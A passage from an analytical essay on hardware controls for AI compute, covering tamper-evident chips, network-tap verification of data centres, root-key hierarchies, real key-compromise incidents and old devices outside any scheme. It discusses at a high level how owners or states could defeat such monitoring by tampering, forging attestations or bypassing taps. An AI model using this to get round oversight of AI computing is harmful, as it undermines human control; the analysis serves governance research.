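Attackers can practice much more cheaply on ordinary devices. Ruining 1,000 accelerators at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, compared with $100,000 for 1,000 phones at $100 each. Attackers also have longer to use what they learn. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, so each new generation can fix known flaws and force attackers to start again, but a car may keep the same chips for 15 years. The microscopes and chip-editing tools that attackers need are also getting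 cheaper, and chipmakers need the same kinds of tools to find faults in their own products.

### Grades of protection

Opening or altering a tamper-resistant device is expensive but possible. A tamper-evident device may be easy to open, but an inspector can tell afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responding device detects an attempt to tamper with it and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat.

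FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for equipment that stores and uses cryptographic keys, has four levels. The table gives their main physical requirements.

| Level | Physical protection | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Encryption software on a PC |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | Office network equipment |
| 3 | A strong case, and keys that erase themselves if someone opens a cover | Most security modules in banks and cloud data centres |
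| 4 | Detection of attempts to break in from any direction, with immediate erasure | IBM's security cards for banks |

A bank's security module holds the keys for tasks such as checking PINs. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The rating shows that a device passed certain tests, but not how much a determined state would have to spend to defeat it.

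Payment terminals follow a separate card-industry standard and erase their keys if someone opens them. Shops must also check their terminals regularly for tampering, and they have good reason to, because criminals who alter a terminal steal from the shop's customers. The owner of a governed laptop would have no such reason to report a broken seal.

Tamper response is hard to build into devices people carry. The sensors need power even when the device is off, which requires a battery that never runs flat. Normal use can also trigger them. Petrie and Aarne suggest sensing radiation, temperature and sudden temperature changes, but travellers put laptops through airport X-ray machines and take phones from warm houses into freezing streets. IBM warns that its cards can disable themselves permanently if they get too hot or cold in storage. If one device in 10,000 reacted by mistake each year, a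 million of the 10 billion covered devices would lose their keys annually.

Designers can avoid the battery by deriving the key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure destroys the key. But Petrie and Aarne note that measuring the enclosure can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. A sealed enclosure also makes repairs difficult. From February 2027, EU rules will require most portable devices to have batteries that owners can replace, so a phone's enclosure could cover the processor but not the whole phone.

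### Private owners, organised groups and states

Ansari sorts attackers into companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. The review is about AI accelerators, so it doesn't include private owners. The closest match is a company trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. Ansari expects such companies to look mostly for software flaws, which existing techniques such as signed firmware can address in principle.

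A private owner has less money than a company but also less to fear, because someone altering their own PC doesn't need anyone else to keep quiet. A company that cheats depends on its staff's silence, and Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in rigging the company's emissions tests. A private owner also doesn't need much skill if someone else sells a kit or publishes a program. Many owners of the original PlayStation fitted chips that let it play copied games without understanding how the chips worked.

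Ansari considers it realistic for well-funded groups to physically attack selected devices, but not to do so on an industrial scale. The thousands of tiny licensing circuits in Petrie's off-switch design would be more exposed than a single sealed enclosure, where designers can concentrate the defences.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they can't estimate the cost per device. Ansari finds it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that openly abandons a treaty could assign thousands of experts to the problem and turn a successful attack into a routine process. Ansari's argument is therefore strongest for states that still want to hide what they are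 doing.

### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

Ansari concludes that protection doesn't have to be perfect, but it should make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and organised groups, and make cheating by states detectable. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks countries' records of nuclear material using inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. A country can break an IAEA seal, but inspectors may find out.

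This works if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss that would follow, and G is the gain from cheating. Inspectors can make p high without examining every chip. If a state has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in a data centre, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided each check is reliable.

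Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seal designs that people could apparently defeat, but they doubt that anyone could do this across much of a data centre unnoticed, especially with cameras running. Ansari concedes that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. Unlike chips, nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border. The IAEA also needs countries' consent, and its inspections take a lot of labour.

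Even so, tamper evidence seems the right standard for accelerators under an agreement that states want to keep. It requires much less of the hardware than tamper-proofing would, but it depends on inspectors having access to the chips.

### Guarding the building instead of the chip

A design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, places even less trust in the chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that neither of two rival states would trust a complex chip made by the other, even after inspecting it. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, "if ever", be able to guarantee tamper protection against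 a highly capable state.

The design puts the monitoring outside the accelerators:

1. Simple splitters copy the light in the data centre's fibre-optic cables. They can consist of little more than fused glass, so both sides can inspect them under a microscope.
2. Devices called network taps hash the copied traffic, like the data-centre edge device described earlier, and send only the hashes to the verifier.
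3. When the verifier challenges a hash, the owner supplies the matching data to a sealed-off group of computers inside the data centre.
4. At least three sets of computers, trusted by the owner, the verifier and a third party respectively, repeat the work and compare their answers before releasing a result.

All this fails if someone can run a hidden cable around the taps. Guards, cameras or sensors would therefore continuously monitor who enters, which equipment they touch, the taps' wiring, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would check the splitters and any seals at random. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The proposal is a working draft in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes, and nobody has built the full system.

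*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives an idea of what guarding such a building involves. It calls for entrances that stop people from slipping in behind someone else, protected cables, and shielded racks for the machines that hold the most sensitive models. The standard is meant to keep thieves out, but a verifier would want many of the same measures. Petrie and colleagues write that early flexHEG systems might also rely on locks, seals and cameras.

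Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They limit their proposal to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. Few of these methods would work in a home. No government could guard billions of homes and inspect their wiring, most households have no staff to interview, and a phone can communicate by radio wherever its owner takes it.

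Random inspection would also deter households much less than states. One broken seal can expose a state's whole programme because the state is responsible for all its chips, while a household is responsible only for its own. Suppose someone has altered 1.2 million gaming cards, enough for the earlier 10^26 FLOP run, and they are spread among 10 billion devices. Checking about 25,000 devices at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered card. But each owner's chance of inspection would be only one in 400,000, so a penalty would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh a gain of $10 from the alteration.

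### What could replace inspectors at home

Devices could be checked when they are repaired or resold. The digital tachograph, which records lorry drivers' hours in the European Union, shows how this might work. Approved workshops must inspect each tachograph at least every two years, and police can check it at the roadside. Inspecting 10 billion devices every two years would require 5 billion checks a year, or about 490,000 full-time inspectors if each check took ten minutes.

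Checking only devices that come in for repair or resale would cost less. But someone who had altered a laptop on purpose could keep it and avoid official repair shops, so these checks would mostly catch people who had unknowingly bought an altered device. Inspectors would also need a quick way to tell whether anyone had opened the chip, and many ordinary chips have no seal to examine.

**Remote signs of tampering.** Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop. Among ordinary devices, a missing signal, like a missed licence renewal, is too common to be a useful warning. A copied key is easier to notice if it appears in many places at once, but an owner who extracts a key and uses it only to imitate the original device may leave no such sign.

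Devices can also check their own parts. O'Gara and colleagues describe component pairing, in which parts compare identification numbers and will not work in an unrecognized combination. This makes it harder to move a chip to another circuit board, but it also obstructs independent repair. Oregon restricted the practice for consumer electronics in a 2024 law.

**Accepting some loss.** Petrie and Aarne argue that protection is good enough if most people would lose more by cheating than they would gain. For ordinary devices, that depends heavily on whether each one must be attacked separately. If altering a gaming card took a technician one hour and $100, altering 1.2 million would cost $120 million and occupy about 700 people for a year. This would probably stop a criminal group, and it would be hard to keep secret. It might not stop a state, since it would add only 10% to the price of a $1,000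 card.

For a project the size of Pluralis's, with about 1,700 cards, the same work would take one technician a year, or each volunteer an hour. If people could download the attack as a program, it would cost almost nothing per card. A universal scheme could therefore work despite slow, expensive physical attacks, but its software flaws would need to be fixed quickly. Small training runs would still be possible on altered devices, so the scheme would poorly address the fear that small amounts of computing power could become dangerous.

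The most realistic of these options seems to be accepting some loss and using remote checks to catch widely copied keys. Routine inspections of every device would need a huge workforce, and voluntary inspections would miss the people they were meant to catch.

### What one opened device gives its owner

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from secure enclaves in products already on sale. A universal scheme should therefore assume that some owners will succeed.

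An owner who has a device's private key can forge reports that make the device appear idle while it trains a model. The owner may also be able to read data that a company encrypted for that device alone. Petrie and Aarne note that one device may be enough to steal a valuable model this way. Evading licences on a large scale would require altering thousands or millions of devices.

Giving each device its own key limits the damage if one is stolen. Someone who steals one laptop's key can't use it to forge reports from another, and the verifier can revoke it without affecting anyone else. The thief also can't use it to sign new licences or certificates, because the regulator and manufacturer keep the keys for signing those elsewhere. Losing one of those signing keys would be far worse than losing a device key.

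Many payment terminals go further by using a new key for each transaction and deleting the old one. A thief who opens such a terminal can't use its current key to decrypt earlier payments. A governed device could protect its usage records in a similar way, so that a stolen key would not expose everything the owner had done.

But revoking a key doesn't restore control of the opened device. Online services can reject the device, but an owner who has disabled its licence check can keep using it offline indefinitely.

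Separate keys also don't stop an attacker from using the same method on every device of the same model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs of AI chips so that one method works on only some of them. Ordinary devices already vary widely, which limits how far a single attack can spread. But an attacker who needs only one forged identity can choose the model with the weakest protection, and among billions of cheap devices, at least one model would probably be very weak.

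## What happens when every device trusts the same keys

Withdrawing trust from one weak device model affects only the people who own it. A problem with a key higher up the chain of trust is much harder to contain, because every device of that brand, or every device in the scheme, relies on that key.

### From the root key to the device

Web browsers already depend on a hierarchy of keys. Mangum (2026) explains in *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* that a browser comes with a list of root certificates. A root authority signs certificates for intermediate authorities, which sign certificates for websites. The browser accepts any site whose chain of certificates leads back to a root on its list.

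A universal chip scheme would probably work the same way. A regulator would hold the root key and sign a certificate for each manufacturer, and each manufacturer would sign certificates for its devices. A verifier could then check any of 10 billion devices using only the root's public key.

Devices also need keys to check the instructions they receive. On a PC, a feature called Secure Boot allows only approved software to run before the operating system starts. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the PC's manufacturer typically owns a platform key that controls who may change the rules. Microsoft and the manufacturer hold other keys that sign changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden software. Every Windows PC with Secure Boot has carried the same set of Microsoft certificates.

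What a thief could do with a key depends on what the key signs.

| Key | What it signs | Could a thief produce false attestations? | Could a thief shut devices down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Manufacturers' certificates | Yes, for invented devices of any brand | Not directly |
| Manufacturer's | Device certificates | Yes, for one brand | Not directly |
| Firmware | Updates | Yes, with firmware that misreports | Yes, with firmware that won't start |
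| Licensing | Usage licences | No, but the thief could license any device | No |
| Revocation | Lists of untrusted devices | No | Yes, if listed devices lose their licences |

Responding to a theft can also cause a shutdown. If a regulator revokes a stolen root key, the certificates on genuine devices become invalid along with those on fakes.

### Stolen keys

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that protect the keys to people's cryptocurrency. A breach of the company's website exposed the authentication key behind the check buyers used to confirm that a wallet was genuine, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). Counterfeit wallets could then pass that check. Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 wallets, but a regulator could not do the same with devices that people carry every day.

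A thief who controls an off switch can do damage much faster. On March 11, 2026, attackers took over an administrator's account at Stryker, an American medical equipment company, and used Microsoft's device-management service to send a genuine "wipe" command. It erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, according to a report cited by Paganini (2026) in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. Stryker took about a month to fully restore its manufacturing, ordering and distribution, and MedTech Dive reported that the disruption delayed medical procedures. The devices were designed to obey the command, so the attackers didn't need to find a flaw in them.

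### Flaws in a shared design

In 2017 researchers found that security chips from Infineon generated weak keys. The chips built each key from prime numbers that followed a pattern, so someone with enough computing power could calculate the private key from the public one. The flaw affected at least a billion chips, including TPMs in Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu computers, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

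About 800,000 Estonian identity cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people who use them to bank, sign contracts and deal with the government. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) gives the timeline. Researchers warned the agency on August 30, an update was ready on October 25, and the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on November 3. Five weeks later, owners had updated about 330,000 cards, or 43%. The authorities planned to revoke the rest permanently on April 1, 2018.

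The Infineon flaw created a risk of false identities, and Estonian authorities then imposed a partial shutdown to remove that risk. Estonia was unusually well prepared because people could update their cards from home, and the cards already contained spare cryptographic software that let them switch to a different kind of key. Other countries had to revoke their affected certificates outright.

A larger case may be under way. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to replace existing cryptography faster, after AI companies privately disclosed discoveries that affect it. Nobody has published the details. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or substantially weaker than people believed. One of these curves, P-256,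 is common in TPMs and in the security chips of phones. US agencies said there was no immediate, widespread threat, but Google plans to make Chrome reject certificate authorities' P-256 keys from March 15, 2027. Some hardware can't be updated to replace P-256, including YubiKey login devices, whose firmware is fixed at manufacture.

### Mistakes by the rightful holder

Many failures happen without anyone stealing a key. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to PC makers, generated test versions of the platform key, probably as examples. Manufacturers sold products that still contained these test keys, although the private halves had become widely known. The security company Binarly discovered the problem in 2024, after it had gone unnoticed for 12 years, and called it PKfail. Candid.Technology reported a later count of 972 affected device models, with test keys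 in 791 of the 10,095 firmware images examined, or about 8%. The affected devices included voting machines, cash machines and medical devices.

An attacker with the test key can run unapproved software while the PC still shows Secure Boot as switched on, so a verifier who relied on that setting would be misled. PCs will be fixed at different times because each manufacturer has to issue its own firmware update. The mistake also keeps happening. *Siemens Fixes SIMATIC IPCs* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Siemens fixed an industrial PC that accepted software signed with a test key.

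The certificate authority eMudhra made a worse mistake with eight intermediate keys. Each should have been an unpredictable 384-bit number, but the first 376 bits were all zeros, which left at most 255 possible values. One private key was the number 4. Anyone who noticed could have impersonated any website to software that trusted eMudhra's root, which was on every major list of roots. The certificates dated from April 2025, and the problem became public 18 months later. Browser makers could update their lists quickly, but Mangum quotes a warning that many cameras, cars and payment terminals have lists frozen until 2039. Mangum thinks simple microcontrollers mostly escaped direct harm.

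In July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent out a faulty update that crashed computers. The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand because they crashed before they could download a fix. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

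Most of those computers belonged to organisations with technical staff. If a faulty update stopped 1% of 10 billion devices, and each needed 15 minutes of skilled work, the repairs would take 25 million hours, or about a year's work for 14,000 people. A government that controlled the update key could also deliberately cause an outage like CrowdStrike's, and a device could not distinguish an abusive order from a proper one.

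### Splitting the key

Suppose a single root key has a 1% chance of compromise each year. The chance that it fails at some point in 30 years is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

Splitting the key among several holders reduces this risk. To split the secret 7 so that any three of five holders can recover it, choose a curve that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

and give the holders its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so the first three holders can calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points fit a curve through any secret at all. Real systems use very large numbers and remainders, and let the holders sign jointly without ever putting the key together.

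If each of five independent holders has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, the chance that at least three are compromised in the same year is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. Over 30 years, that comes to about 0.03%.

This figure assumes that a compromised holder gets a new share within the year. If nobody ever replaced a compromised share, the chance of losing three within 30 years would be about 11%. PKfail lasted 12 years and the eMudhra keys 18 months, so replacement within a year is a demanding assumption.

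Independence is an even more demanding one. If all five holders have a 0.1% chance each year of failing together, because they use the same signing software or the same mathematics, that alone gives

1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3%,

about 100 times the risk from separate failures. And 0.1% may be too low, given that the Infineon flaw and the NSA's warning came only nine years apart. At 1% a year, the shared flaw would bring the total back to 26%, and splitting the key would have achieved almost nothing.

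Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but obstruction easier. The table uses the same 1% yearly risk, prompt replacement and no shared flaw.

| Signatures needed | Chance of forgery within 30 years | Holders who can block any action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 78% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.9% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00015% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | Less than 0.000001% | 1 |

If an action needs three signatures out of five, any three key holders can block it by withholding theirs. How much this matters depends on what devices do when no signature arrives. If stopping a device requires a signed order, a deadlock only prevents the regulator from enforcing its rules. But in Petrie's off-switch design, chips stop unless someone keeps signing licences, and a flexHEG device can stop if it misses an update. Under rules like those, three holders could shut down every device by refusing to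 sign.

Having rival states hold the shares would make the key harder to steal, because a spy who stole one state's share would still need two more from governments that guard their secrets from each other. But rival states are also more likely than most holders to refuse to cooperate. Allies could be a problem too, since three friendly governments could act as a single holder.

Organisations can already use a limited form of split control. After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged them to require a second administrator's approval before anyone could wipe devices. This would have made the attack harder, though an intruder who can create new administrator accounts may also be able to supply the second approval.

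### Other ways to limit the damage

Using several manufacturers and designs makes a total failure less likely. If five suppliers each made a fifth of all devices, a flaw in one supplier's design would affect 2 billion devices instead of 10 billion. But if each supplier had a 1% chance of such a failure every year, the chance of at least one within 30 years would be 78%, so a regulator would face smaller crises more often. Different brands may also contain the same parts. In 2017, a flaw in a shared part affected both Lenovo and HP computers.

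To protect against a mathematical breakthrough, devices could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. Newer signatures, designed to resist quantum computers, are larger. One standard type takes up 2,420 bytes instead of 64, so a licence that used it would no longer fit in a text message.

A device that can accept a new root key can recover from a theft or a flaw, and Microsoft is now trying this on a huge scale. Its original Secure Boot certificates, issued in 2011, expired between June 24 and October 19, 2026. Most PCs receive the replacements automatically. Others first need new firmware from a manufacturer that may no longer support them, because only the manufacturer can authorise changes at the root level. *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft had held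 back the update on some PCs where it failed.

A different set of certificates, used by Windows Update, will expire next. Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) gives deadlines of May 17 and June 19, 2027, depending on the device, after which PCs without the required updates may lose access to Windows Update.

Replacing a key works best before anyone has stolen it, because a thief with the key that authorises changes could install their own root key. Petrie's circuits avoid that danger by storing the regulator's public key in permanent memory, but then nobody can replace it, so if the matching private key were stolen, every chip would keep accepting the thief's licences. A compromise would be to build several public keys into each chip, keep the matching private keys in different places, and let chips permanently retire a key by blowing a fuse.

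**Public logs.** Several major browsers reject a website's certificate unless it appears in a public log, so a thief can't use a stolen signing key to fool them without leaving a record. In the eMudhra case, the logs held no entries for the eight weak certificates, so browser makers could be fairly confident that attackers had not used them against people whose browsers enforced the rule. Much other software doesn't check the logs, and nobody knows whether attackers used the certificates against it.

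A chip regulator could log every device certificate, firmware update and licence. Ten billion devices with 30-day licences would generate about 120 billion entries a year, or only 12 terabytes at 100 bytes each. The entries would have to hide device numbers, or anyone could see when a particular phone renewed its licence. A log reveals misuse only after it has begun. Offline devices would need a signed receipt from the log with each licence, and the key that signs those receipts would be another key that every device trusts.

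PCs that miss the new Secure Boot certificates still start normally, run programs and install ordinary updates. Microsoft (2026) warns that they won't get new protections for the startup process, so their security declines gradually. This failure is far milder than CrowdStrike's and a good model for consumer devices. The drawback for a regulator is that if devices kept working when the licensing system failed, anyone who wanted to escape the rules could try to make it fail.

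### An off switch in wartime

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the US Chip Security Act, argues that attackers could exploit a built-in kill switch to disable all American-made chips and the systems that depend on them. The Center overstates the bill's requirements, since the Senate version would only have required officials to study ways of modifying smuggled chips. But its argument applies strongly to a universal scheme, where the same switch would be built into phones, power stations, hospitals and the computers needed to repair the damage.

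Attackers have already used mass wiping in an international conflict. The Iran-linked group Handala claimed the Stryker attack and called it retaliation for a strike on a girls' school in southern Iran, according to Reuters' *Stryker says manufacturing mostly restored after cyberattack* (2026). The attackers reached the company's devices through a single administrator's account. A key that could stop every processor in a country would be far more valuable to an enemy, who could spend years and billions of dollars trying to steal it.

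An enemy might be able to disable every device without the key, by destroying the licensing service. If 10 billion devices had 30-day licences, renewed them halfway through and stopped working when they lapsed, the attack would have no visible effect for 15 days. Then about 670 million devices would stop each day until none worked.

Defenders of hardware controls have partly anticipated this. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Nobody could trigger flexHEG's self-destruct circuit remotely. A quorum of the states in charge of flexHEG's rules could also lengthen the time a chip may run between updates, which would help if they acted before a war cut communications. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among possible baseline rules, which could guarantee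 a chip's owner certain uses whatever happened later.

These safeguards are fairly convincing against a hacker or a single rogue government, but weaker against a war between the key holders, who could block renewals by refusing to sign or by destroying each other's signing offices. Both proposals concern large-scale AI computing, and a country that lost all its AI accelerators would suffer badly but could still run its water supply and call up its reservists.

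A universal scheme could avoid most of this danger by using attestation without any power to stop devices. An enemy who stole the root key could then flood the regulator with false reports, but ordinary devices would keep running. However, if banks, hospitals and phone networks came to refuse any device without a valid attestation, withdrawing the root would cut off nearly everyone from those services.

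## Processors outside the scheme: old devices, FPGAs, open designs and older factories

A thief who steals the root key can't use it against a device that has no controls, and many such devices would stay in use for decades. Most would be older than the rules. The rest would be new chips that can't support useful controls, or that come from designers and factories the regulator has no power over.

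### How long old devices last

If devices go out of use at a steady rate, the fraction left after t years is

(1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for half of them to disappear. With a half-life of four years, a quarter remain after eight years and an eighth after twelve. Getting below 1% takes about 27 years.

Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, put the world's stock of PCs at about 1.5 billion, according to heise online's *Windows 10*. People also own roughly five billion phones. If half of the remaining devices went out of use every four years, about 190 million of those PCs and 625 million of those phones would still be in use twelve years after every factory switched to controlled chips. The steady rate is a simplification, because few devices fail in their first two years and some industrial computers run for 20.

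Factories would also need time to switch. CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for developing controls for AI chips, and Ansari cites an estimate of another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. Half of the old PCs and phones would still be in use four years after ordinary factories switched.

How much the remaining old devices matter depends on the danger. If new devices got 1.35 times faster each year, the rate Dean estimated for AI chips of a given size, the uncontrolled eighth would supply less than 1% of all computing power after twelve years and would be nearly irrelevant to frontier training. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability fell threefold a year, as in the earlier example of redesigned chips, it would fall about 530,000-fold over those twelve years, while the stock of old devices would fall only eightfold. Waiting for old devices to wear out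 would then do very little to reduce a danger that arises at a fixed level of ability.

### What happened when Windows 11 required a security chip

Microsoft came close to running an experiment on this when it released Windows 11 in October 2021. Windows 11 officially requires a TPM 2.0 security chip, and TechSpot reported that this requirement ruled out most processors from before 2017. Microsoft also requires a processor from an approved list, so the results don't isolate the effect of the security chip.

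Windows users were slow to switch to Windows 11, which took 1,371 days (three years and nine months) to overtake Windows 10, by TechSpot's count. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. That month, 41.7% of Windows PCs still ran it, according to figures from the web-traffic firm Statcounter cited in TechRadar's *Windows 10 end of life has been and gone* (2025). If there were 1.5 billion Windows PCs, that was about 625 million machines.

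Clarke gave a higher figure on an earnings call in November 2025, saying that 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but hadn't switched, and another 500 million couldn't run it. Clarke was speaking from memory, and these numbers imply that only 500 million PCs were on Windows 11. But Windows 11 passed a billion users towards the end of 2025, according to *Windows 11 breaks the billion-user mark, faster than Windows 10* (Pippig, 2026). The number of PCs not running Windows 11 was probably between 500 million and a billion.

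Businesses then moved fairly quickly. Lansweeper, which tracks companies' equipment, found Windows 10 on about half of PCs in early 2025, about 40% as the deadline approached and 16.9% of business PCs in August 2026, according to Windows Latest (2026). Statcounter's monthly figures, which also cover home users, are only a rough guide. They show Windows 10 falling 9.5 percentage points in one month, to 26.27% in February 2026, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026). A fall that large would mean more than 140 million PCs, far too many for people to have replaced or upgraded so quickly. A machine-written bulletin, DoNews' *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%* (2026), reports a rise to 30.14% by August.

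Microsoft did not try to stop old PCs from working when it ended support for Windows 10. According to its *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025*, the computers will still function but will be at greater risk from viruses without security updates. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft offered consumers another year of updates for $30, or free if they synced their settings to its cloud. Businesses had to pay $61 per PC for the first year, and the price doubles each year, so three years would cost $427 per PC.

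In June 2026 Microsoft gave consumers a second year of free Windows 10 security updates, until October 12, 2027, though owners still have to enrol in the update programme. It announced the extension in an editor's note on an old blog post (Bissett 2026, *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*). A memory shortage was raising PC prices at the time (James 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). In September 2026 Microsoft fixed 966 flaws in one day, and Bissett notes that a Windows 10 PC outside the programme received none of the fixes.

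A government could impose harsher penalties than Microsoft did, but it would face more pressure to relax them. Microsoft gave owners four years' notice and still had to extend its deadline. By Clarke's figures, half of the PCs that had not been upgraded already had suitable hardware, so a regulator that relied on owners to install free software would miss many devices that could run it.

### Ways to deal with the old stock

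A regulator could update old devices, buy them back, keep them off networks or wait for them to wear out.

| Method | Best suited to | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Recent phones and PCs that already hold a private key | Engineering and support | Devices without a key, or whose manufacturer no longer issues updates |
| Buying back | Gaming cards and other powerful hardware | $20 billion for 20 million cards at $1,000 each | Owners who would rather keep theirs |
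| Refusing network access | Phones | Replacement phones, often for people who can least afford them | Devices that work offline or behind a router |
| Waiting | Devices with little computing power | Nothing | An eighth of the stock after 12 years |

A firmware update is the cheapest way to reach a large number of devices, but it can't add a protected key to a chip that has nowhere to store one. Owners of some desktop PCs can instead plug a TPM module into a socket, though they can remove it just as easily. Phones have no room for such a module. When Microsoft announced its TPM requirement in June 2021, resellers raised the price of the modules from about $25 to about $100.

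Buying back every device, at $200 per PC and $100 per phone, would cost $800 billion. Buying back only the table's 20 million gaming cards (an assumed number, for cards that reach about 10^14 FLOP per second) would cost less than one $30 billion data centre. But if the programme were voluntary, the people who most wanted uncontrolled cards would keep them. Even if owners sold 90%, two million would remain, which is enough for the earlier 10^26 FLOP run, although someone would have to gather 1.2 million of them.

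Network operators can refuse old phones by their identity numbers, as they do stolen ones. When Australian operators closed their 3G networks in October 2024, a new rule also made them refuse service to some newer phones that could no longer call the emergency number. A home internet provider usually sees only the customer's router, so it can't tell which PCs are connected to it. Refusing internet access would obstruct training spread over many homes, but not training on gaming cards wired together in one room.

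Buying back the most powerful hardware and letting the rest wear out seems the most sensible combination. It would cost tens of billions of dollars and let most owners keep their devices, but it would leave hundreds of millions of devices that can run small models.

### Existing data-centre chips

The flexHEG proposals concentrate on accelerators, where the old stock matters much more. If the 15.7 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate had a four-year half-life, about two million would still work after twelve years. That is more than twice the 870,000 needed for a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run, although frontier runs would probably be much larger by then.

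Aarne and Petrie propose a census of data-centre chips, after which they hope manufacturers could recall and retrofit some of the chips. The others would stay on a register, and inspectors would visit sites at random to check that the registered owner still had each chip and hadn't added it to a powerful unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie concede that the count would never be complete, partly because a government could press companies to falsify their records. They expect the missing computing power to be comparable to that from other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

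Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. flexHEG's designers, quoted by Ansari, were more cautious, writing that high physical security "could take several years". An early retrofit would therefore suit rules backed by inspections better than rules that have to hold without inspectors.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on general-purpose chips, or on fast networking, to keep the existing stock of uncontrolled consumer hardware from growing more dangerous. The tax would encourage manufacturers to sell more devices like games consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. It would raise little opposition from people who only want to play games, but programmers would pay more for their tools.

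### FPGAs

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. It contains a grid of small lookup tables that can each act as any simple logic circuit, and switches that control how the tables connect. An engineer describes the circuit they want, and software turns the description into a configuration file, which sets the tables and switches each time the chip starts. Loading a different file can turn the same chip from a radio receiver into a video encoder. FPGAs are common in telephone networks, radar and medical scanners, and chip designers use them to test new processors before manufacture.

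The designer of an accelerator knows which circuits multiply matrices and can put a meter or a licence check beside them. On an FPGA, those circuits don't exist until the owner loads a file, and the next file may put them somewhere else. Many FPGAs have built-in multipliers whose use a fixed counter could measure, but radar and video processing use the same multipliers, and an engineer can build more from the lookup tables. The owner can also load a complete processor with no root of trust. It might run at 100 million cycles a second, about as fast as a PC from the 1990s, which is enough for simple programs.

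A regulator could instead control which files the chip accepts. Large FPGAs can already refuse a configuration file that lacks the right signature, although the owner normally chooses the key. Amazon, which rents out FPGAs in its data centres, makes customers submit their designs, checks them for certain harmful circuits and produces the final file itself. But recognising a circuit that could damage the chip is much easier than telling whether a grid of multipliers is for AI or radar. Engineers also constantly produce new versions of their designs, and each would need approval.

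Existing export rules avoid this problem by using properties that don't depend on the file. The United States restricts FPGAs that have more than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or whose fast data links can carry at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. The seller knows both numbers before the chip leaves the factory.

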